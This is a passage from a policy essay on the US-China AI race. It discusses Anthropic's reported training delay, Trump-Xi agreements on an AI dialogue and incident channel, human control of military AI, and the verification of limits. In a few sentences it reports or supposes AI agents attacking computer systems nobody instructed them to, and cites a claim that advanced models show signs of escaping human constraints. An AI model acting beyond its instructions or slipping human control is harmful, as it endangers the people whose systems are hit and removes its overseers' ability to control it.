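Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think it is far from tiny, and they list other risks that don't depend on it. Someone could use an obedient AGI to seize power. A country about to lose the race could attack first. Rapid change could bring down one institution after another, or people could gradually hand so many decisions to machines that they lose control of their own societies. These risks rest on different assumptions, so doubting one is not a reason to dismiss the others. The paper assumes that all of them get worse if companies hurry, citing Armstrong's model and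 later work, including a 2024 paper by Nicholas Emery-Xu and colleagues.

They also doubt that coming first would let a country dominate the others, and without that prospect, countries would have much less reason to take terrible risks.

In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) finds a contradiction in the usual argument. People who want America to win often say that AI will be powerful enough to outweigh factories, energy, allies and everything else that makes a country strong, yet they assume that the American government would still control something that powerful. Bauschard agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks people assert the danger of a Chinese lead more often than they demonstrate it.

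The case for racing depends on an AI that is strong enough to defeat an army and still obeys its owner. Such an AI is possible, but companies would have to solve the problem of control while hurrying, when they are least likely to succeed.

AI Impacts, a research group, distinguishes people who are racing from a situation that rewards racing. "We have to win" can excuse putting other people in danger only if the situation is a race. Many companies are behaving as though it is, but that doesn't prove that it is, because they may all be making the same mistake.

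Most of these objections do not defeat the argument that a lead can make AI safer. But a lead helps only if the leading country gives up some of it to work on safety, rather than using all of it to get further ahead. Politicians who talk about a race rarely say when they would stop racing.

### Anthropic's six weeks

In July 2026, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement asking the American government to support international work on ways to slow AI down. The signatories, who work inside the competition, wrote that every company and country was under "intense competitive pressure" not to slow down alone, which is what the models predict.

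Amodei took up the same theme in his September essay. He called for the industry to slow down, partly because AI had begun to speed up its own development. He also cited an incident in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack.

Two months later, Amodei (2026) published a sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, and announced in it that Anthropic had already slowed down. The company had delayed pretraining, the long first stage of building a model, from November to January. It wanted at least six more weeks to protect the model's parameters from theft and to improve its alignment, meaning how reliably it does what its developers intend. Lotz (2026) reported in the Axios article *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that no security incident had caused the delay and that Amodei said it could be extended.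 Anthropic would also wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it in research to make later models more capable.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Forecasters thought it would make little difference to when dangerous AI arrived. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, estimated that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, mainly because Anthropic's researchers would keep working on better methods in the meantime. Lifland thought this estimate was slightly too low.

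Waiting periods would do more. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the same group's model to estimate how long such periods would delay superintelligence.

| Measure | What it delays | Estimated delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week pretraining delay | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
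| 14-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |

A waiting period has a limited effect because researchers can keep using their previous model, which is usually only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that slowing down might provide "an extra year or two", and none of these measures comes close to that. All the estimates come from one model of how AI speeds up its own development, so they could all be wrong in the same way. The waiting-period estimates also assume that the rule stays in force throughout the acceleration.

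The pretraining delay is also meant to do more than postpone dangerous AI. If Anthropic used the six weeks to stop a foreign government from stealing its next model, the benefit could be large even if dangerous AI arrived only three days later.

The delay is evidence that competition doesn't rule out all caution, since a company with close rivals gave up time without a law or an agreement requiring it to. But if the delay set Anthropic back only a few days, it wasn't a very hard test of the company's willingness to fall behind. The delay fits Armstrong's model quite well, because a team with a small lead can take a few precautions and still stay ahead.

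Anthropic may also have gained from the delay. It had gone public less than two weeks before the announcement, and a reputation for safety can attract customers and staff. Amodei says openly that this is part of the plan. He asks recruits who join because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. He calls this a "race to the top". Armstrong's model assumes that safety sets a company back in the race. If Amodei is right, that isn't always true, and competition could sometimes make AI safer.

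Fear of losing still limited how far Amodei was willing to go. He rejected a complete pause, partly because "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first", though he also cited AI's benefits and his belief that companies can build it safely. Lifland would pause now and seek a deal with China, but even he would resume if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race. He thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years of slower development. The American lead over China is much shorter than that, so on his view the United States can't gain enough time by slowing down on its own.

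## Can the two governments agree on limits while they compete?

A country that slows AI down alone may lose ground, so many people who favour slowing down hope for an agreement between the United States and China. The two governments have agreed on a few things while competing, but on nothing so far that would slow either down. In 2026 Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen. They set up talks on AI risks and a channel for AI incidents. According to the American Treasury secretary, they also agreed that humans must be involved in major military decisions.

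The two governments had one earlier promise to build on. In November 2023 they agreed to hold formal talks on AI, and officials met in Geneva in May 2024. Sun's *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation* (2026) called that meeting a cautious but meaningful step, while Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) judged the results of the talks "modest". In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi met in Lima, Peru, and affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Three years earlier, Eric Schmidt's commission had recommended seeking such a promise. Both governments included it in their published accounts of the meeting, so neither could easily deny it later. The promise included no inspections, but it was believable because no leader has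 much reason to let a computer program start a nuclear war.

### Beijing and Washington

Trump visited Beijing in mid-May. Four months later, Stan (2026) wrote in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the two leaders had discussed guardrails for AI there but signed nothing. The title is slightly too harsh, because a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said on 19 May that the leaders had agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to gov.cn, the Chinese government's website. But the mood was not very friendly. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed recent American complaints, including a memo in which Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI.

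Officials held the promised talks in September, the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026), a Xinhua report, described them as part of trade consultations. The Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part and focused on setting up a channel for AI incidents. Attaching AI safety to trade talks gave it a regular place on the agenda, but a tariff dispute could now interrupt the AI discussions.

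Trump played down the subject in public. On the day of the summit, he wrote that superintelligence would be a big topic but "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026)). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) contrasted this with what his officials were doing. Two days earlier, *The Narrow Path to a Trump-Xi AI Deal* (Campbell, 2026) had predicted, roughly correctly, that a sweeping agreement to slow AI was unlikely but that the leaders might cooperate on its most dangerous risks.

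The White House announced the results in a fact sheet late on 25 September. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes its main sentence on AI, which says the two countries had established a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue to exchange views on risks and benefits". The two countries would also open a channel for "SI incidents". The next day, China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published nearly the same two points in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings*.

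The two governments' accounts differed mainly on what to call the technology. According to the White House, the leaders had agreed to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Trump prefers the new term because he thinks "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The Chinese ministry wrote "AI" throughout and didn't mention a change of name, so only the American government has confirmed the change.

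The word "superintelligence" could cause confusion if the two countries ever agree on a real limit. The White House uses it for AI in general, whereas most researchers reserve it for something much more advanced. If an American official promised that superintelligence will never choose a target, he could mean the software the US military uses today, while a Chinese official might think the promise was about a machine that nobody has built.

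The incident channel is the most practical result of the September summit. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, noted that some people had compared it to the Cold War "red telephone". Suppose a swarm of AI agents belonging to an American company breaks into Chinese hospital computers without being told to. Beijing might take this for an attack by the American government, and a quick, believable explanation over the channel could prevent retaliation.

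Neither government has published a definition of an incident or said what it would have to tell the other about one. Before the summit, the United States had proposed alerts for incidents that threatened national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). That definition would let each government judge which incidents counted, and a government might well decide not to count an accident that embarrassed it.

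The two governments were also working on an ordinary military channel. The Chinese ministry wrote that the two armed forces would conclude a memorandum on crisis communication "as soon as possible". CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, but analysts in the article valued the new working groups because they might stop disputes from escalating.

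### Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during a summit of Pacific economies in Shenzhen. Ng (2026), in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*, reported that the meeting lasted an hour. The two leaders also discussed tariffs, farm exports, Iran and Taiwan, so they can't have spent long on AI.

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that the leaders had agreed to establish "minimum guardrails" for AI safety. It also reported that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence with great interest, without going into a specific definition.

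Bessent was more specific the next day, telling CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in "any military decisions that SI makes" and not to let AI act on its own in major military actions (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report). He called the agreement one of the trip's main achievements. It may be what BigGo Finance meant by guardrails, though Reuters does not quote Bessent using that word.

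The Chinese account is much less definite. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) reports that Xi said the two countries should work together against AI's safety risks and make sure AI always remains under human control. This is compatible with what Bessent described, but Xinhua presents it as a call by Xi, not an agreement between the two men, and doesn't mention military decisions or guardrails.

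| Point | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Regular dialogue (September) | Agreed, as the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" | Agreed, as the "AI Dialogue" |
| Channel for incidents (September) | Agreed | Agreed |
| Next exchange (September) | By November 2026 | In November 2026 |
| New name for AI (September) | Agreed | Not mentioned |
| Humans involved in major military decisions (November) | Agreed, according to Bessent | Xi called for AI to stay under human control |

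If Bessent is right, the Shenzhen promise goes further than the one Biden and Xi made in Lima, because it covers conventional war as well as nuclear weapons. It is also much less firmly established, because the evidence for it is an interview with the US Treasury secretary, whereas both governments wrote down the Lima promise. Each side chooses what to emphasize, so Bessent could be right even though Xinhua didn't mention the promise. But a Chinese general who wanted to ignore it could say that China never made it.

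Bessent also described the promise in two different ways. In the broad version, humans take part in "any" military decision that AI makes. In the narrow one, a human must be involved before a "major" operation begins. A drone that loses contact with its operator and picks its own target would break the broad promise, but perhaps not the narrow one. "Involved" is also vague, since it covers both an officer who studies one target for an hour and an officer who approves a list of 500 in a minute. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, reported nine days after the meeting that neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

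Neither country gave up much even on the broad reading. China already forbids AI from commanding its armed forces, and American generals don't want to lose control of their weapons either. The promise might become harder to keep if fighting speeds up as some Chinese military thinkers expect, because the side that waited for a human decision could lose.

It is unclear whether the two governments have held any talks under the new dialogue since September. The Korea Times interpreted the November date as a reference to the Shenzhen summit. If a conversation between the two presidents counts as the next exchange, they met their deadline, but an hour that also covered tariffs and Taiwan is a poor substitute for a working session between specialists.

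### Competing in the same week

The Commerce Department issued its rule against renting American chips to Chinese companies through overseas data centres on 16 November, three days before the Shenzhen meeting. China had proposed export controls of its own between the Washington and Shenzhen summits. On 20 November, the day Bessent described the military agreement, two House chairmen published their report on the danger of Chinese open-weight models.

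Bessent saw no conflict between the agreement and the race. In the same interview he said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that people were using in cyberattacks. He argued that a rule requiring humans to approve major operations had nothing to do with competition.

He was right about that particular rule. Requiring a general to approve air strikes does not slow a laboratory's training of its next model, but a limit on training powerful models would affect who leads. So the Shenzhen agreement is little evidence of whether the two governments could accept limits on the race itself.

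Trump opposed broader rules at the same summit, warning that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Kratsios had written in September that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that the United States rejected any "globalist scheme of control". The American government had also asked the G20 group of large economies not to govern AI.

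This position still allows an agreement between two countries. The United States and the Soviet Union limited their missiles by treaty without giving control to a world body. But those treaties were binding and increasingly detailed, and an administration that dislikes regulating its own AI companies may not want to regulate them through a treaty with China.

### What do Chinese official voices say about the race?

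Official Chinese outlets often reject the idea of a race when they address foreigners. Beijing Review, a state-owned English-language magazine, has rejected the metaphor outright. In June, People's Daily Online (2026) quoted experts who called AI a shared asset of humanity, and accused some American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing China's AI industry.

But Chinese outlets do compare the two countries when the comparison favors China. Asia Times (2026) reported before the Washington summit that Chinese state media and commentators thought Trump had sought talks because he feared China was gaining an advantage. They pointed to the AI partnerships China had formed with 28 countries at its Shanghai conference in July. The Global Times article that put Kimi K3 on the "China team" came out the same summer.

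China's rejection of the race metaphor is probably mostly messaging. China wants other countries to use its open models, and it benefits if they see American chip controls as an attack on a shared resource. The view can still be sincere, because the government's main AI programme aims to spread AI through the economy, which many countries can do at once without anyone losing.

Chinese commentators have also been suspicious of American calls to slow AI down. Experts quoted by Global Times described them as a way to contain China. These were the views of individual experts in a newspaper with little authority, so they don't show how the government would respond to a serious offer.

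A Chinese official could reasonably suspect that Americans who call for a slowdown mainly want China to slow down. If both countries stopped developing AI today, the United States would stay about seven months ahead. Dario Amodei, the best-known American executive calling for a slowdown, also says that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, and his company has lobbied for tighter controls on chip exports.

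Countries that are behind have objected to this kind of deal before. In the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, Japan agreed to limit its battleship tonnage to three-fifths of the American or British total. Many Japanese naval officers resented the ratio, and in 1934 Japan announced it was leaving the treaty. A freeze on AI would raise the same problem unless China got something in return, such as access to better chips.

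The Qiushi essay of November 2026 is harder to dismiss as messaging for foreigners, because the journal's readers include party officials. Besides warning about human survival, it said the most advanced models already showed signs of escaping human constraints. A writer who only wanted to make China look good abroad could have kept to safer subjects, such as sharing AI with poor countries.

The essay still isn't a policy. It was about global AI governance and appeared in the month of the Shenzhen summit, so it may have been partly intended to support China's position in the talks. It did not call for slowing down, and the State Council still wants AI throughout the economy. Xi's statement in Shenzhen that AI must always remain under human control is better evidence of the official position, though much vaguer.

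The Qiushi essay and the experts in Global Times don't contradict each other. A Chinese official can believe both that superintelligence might kill everyone and that an American proposal to slow down is a trick. Amodei holds a similar pair of views about China. Both governments could become much more frightened of AI and still not agree to slow it down, because neither trusts the other to slow down.

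### What would make a limit credible?

Countries have less need to check that a promise is being kept when nobody is tempted to break it, as with human control of nuclear weapons. When breaking it would bring a real advantage, each country will want to see what the other is doing. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 had no inspections. The Soviet Union signed it and then secretly expanded its biological weapons programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Russia's president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted this in 1992.

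Human involvement in military decisions is especially hard to verify. A missile looks the same whether a person or a program ordered its launch. To check, foreign inspectors would have to examine command software, which would also teach them how to defeat it. Neither military is likely to allow that. Each country could keep records showing who approved each strike, but the other would have to trust that they were accurate.

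A limit on training large models would be easier to check, because training takes huge numbers of advanced chips and a lot of electricity. Only a few companies make the best chips, and satellites can photograph large data centres. Inspectors could count the chips inside, but they would find it much harder to tell whether the chips were being used to train a forbidden model or to answer customers' questions. A country might also hide smaller sites or rent computing power abroad. Better methods let developers get the same results with fewer chips, so any limit would need regular revision.

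Reporting incidents requires less trust, and the rules for nuclear accidents provide a model. When a reactor exploded at Chernobyl in April 1986, the Soviet government said nothing publicly for two days, until workers at a Swedish nuclear plant had detected the radiation. Five months later, countries adopted a convention on early notification of nuclear accidents. Under it, a government must report any release of radioactive material that could affect safety in another country, and give details including the time, place and likely cause. The American and Chinese governments could write similar rules for AI, perhaps starting with any system that attacks foreign computers without being instructed to.

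An AI incident would be easier to conceal than the Chernobyl accident, which sent radiation drifting over Sweden. Reporting one might also reveal what a secret model can do. So governments may report only the accidents that the other side would notice anyway. Even those reports could be valuable, because the accidents the other side notices are the ones it is most likely to mistake for attacks.

The channel also has to work when relations are bad. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon off South Carolina, the Pentagon asked for a call between the two defence ministers and China refused. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking before a crisis comes. Routine reports of small incidents would be one way to build that habit, since officials who already know each other are more likely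 to take each other's calls.

Finally, a government that breaks a limit has to face a penalty. Neither government has announced one for ignoring the incident channel or leaving a machine in charge of an attack. The obvious American penalty would be to cut off chip exports to China, but the United States already restricts them for reasons unrelated to China's conduct on AI safety. A threat to withhold something works only if the other side can get it by behaving well. Washington could offer to relax some controls in return for inspections, but supporters of the controls would see this as giving up the American lead.

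China could threaten to walk out of the AI talks. In July 2024 it suspended talks on nuclear arms control because the United States was selling weapons to Taiwan. That penalty was unrelated to whether either country had kept a promise about nuclear weapons. If Beijing treats the AI dialogue the same way, the talks will stop whenever the two countries quarrel about something else.

Trump and Xi expect to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. They could start by including the same sentence about human control of military decisions in their governments' published accounts of the meeting. The commitment would be no easier to verify, but China could no longer deny having agreed to it.
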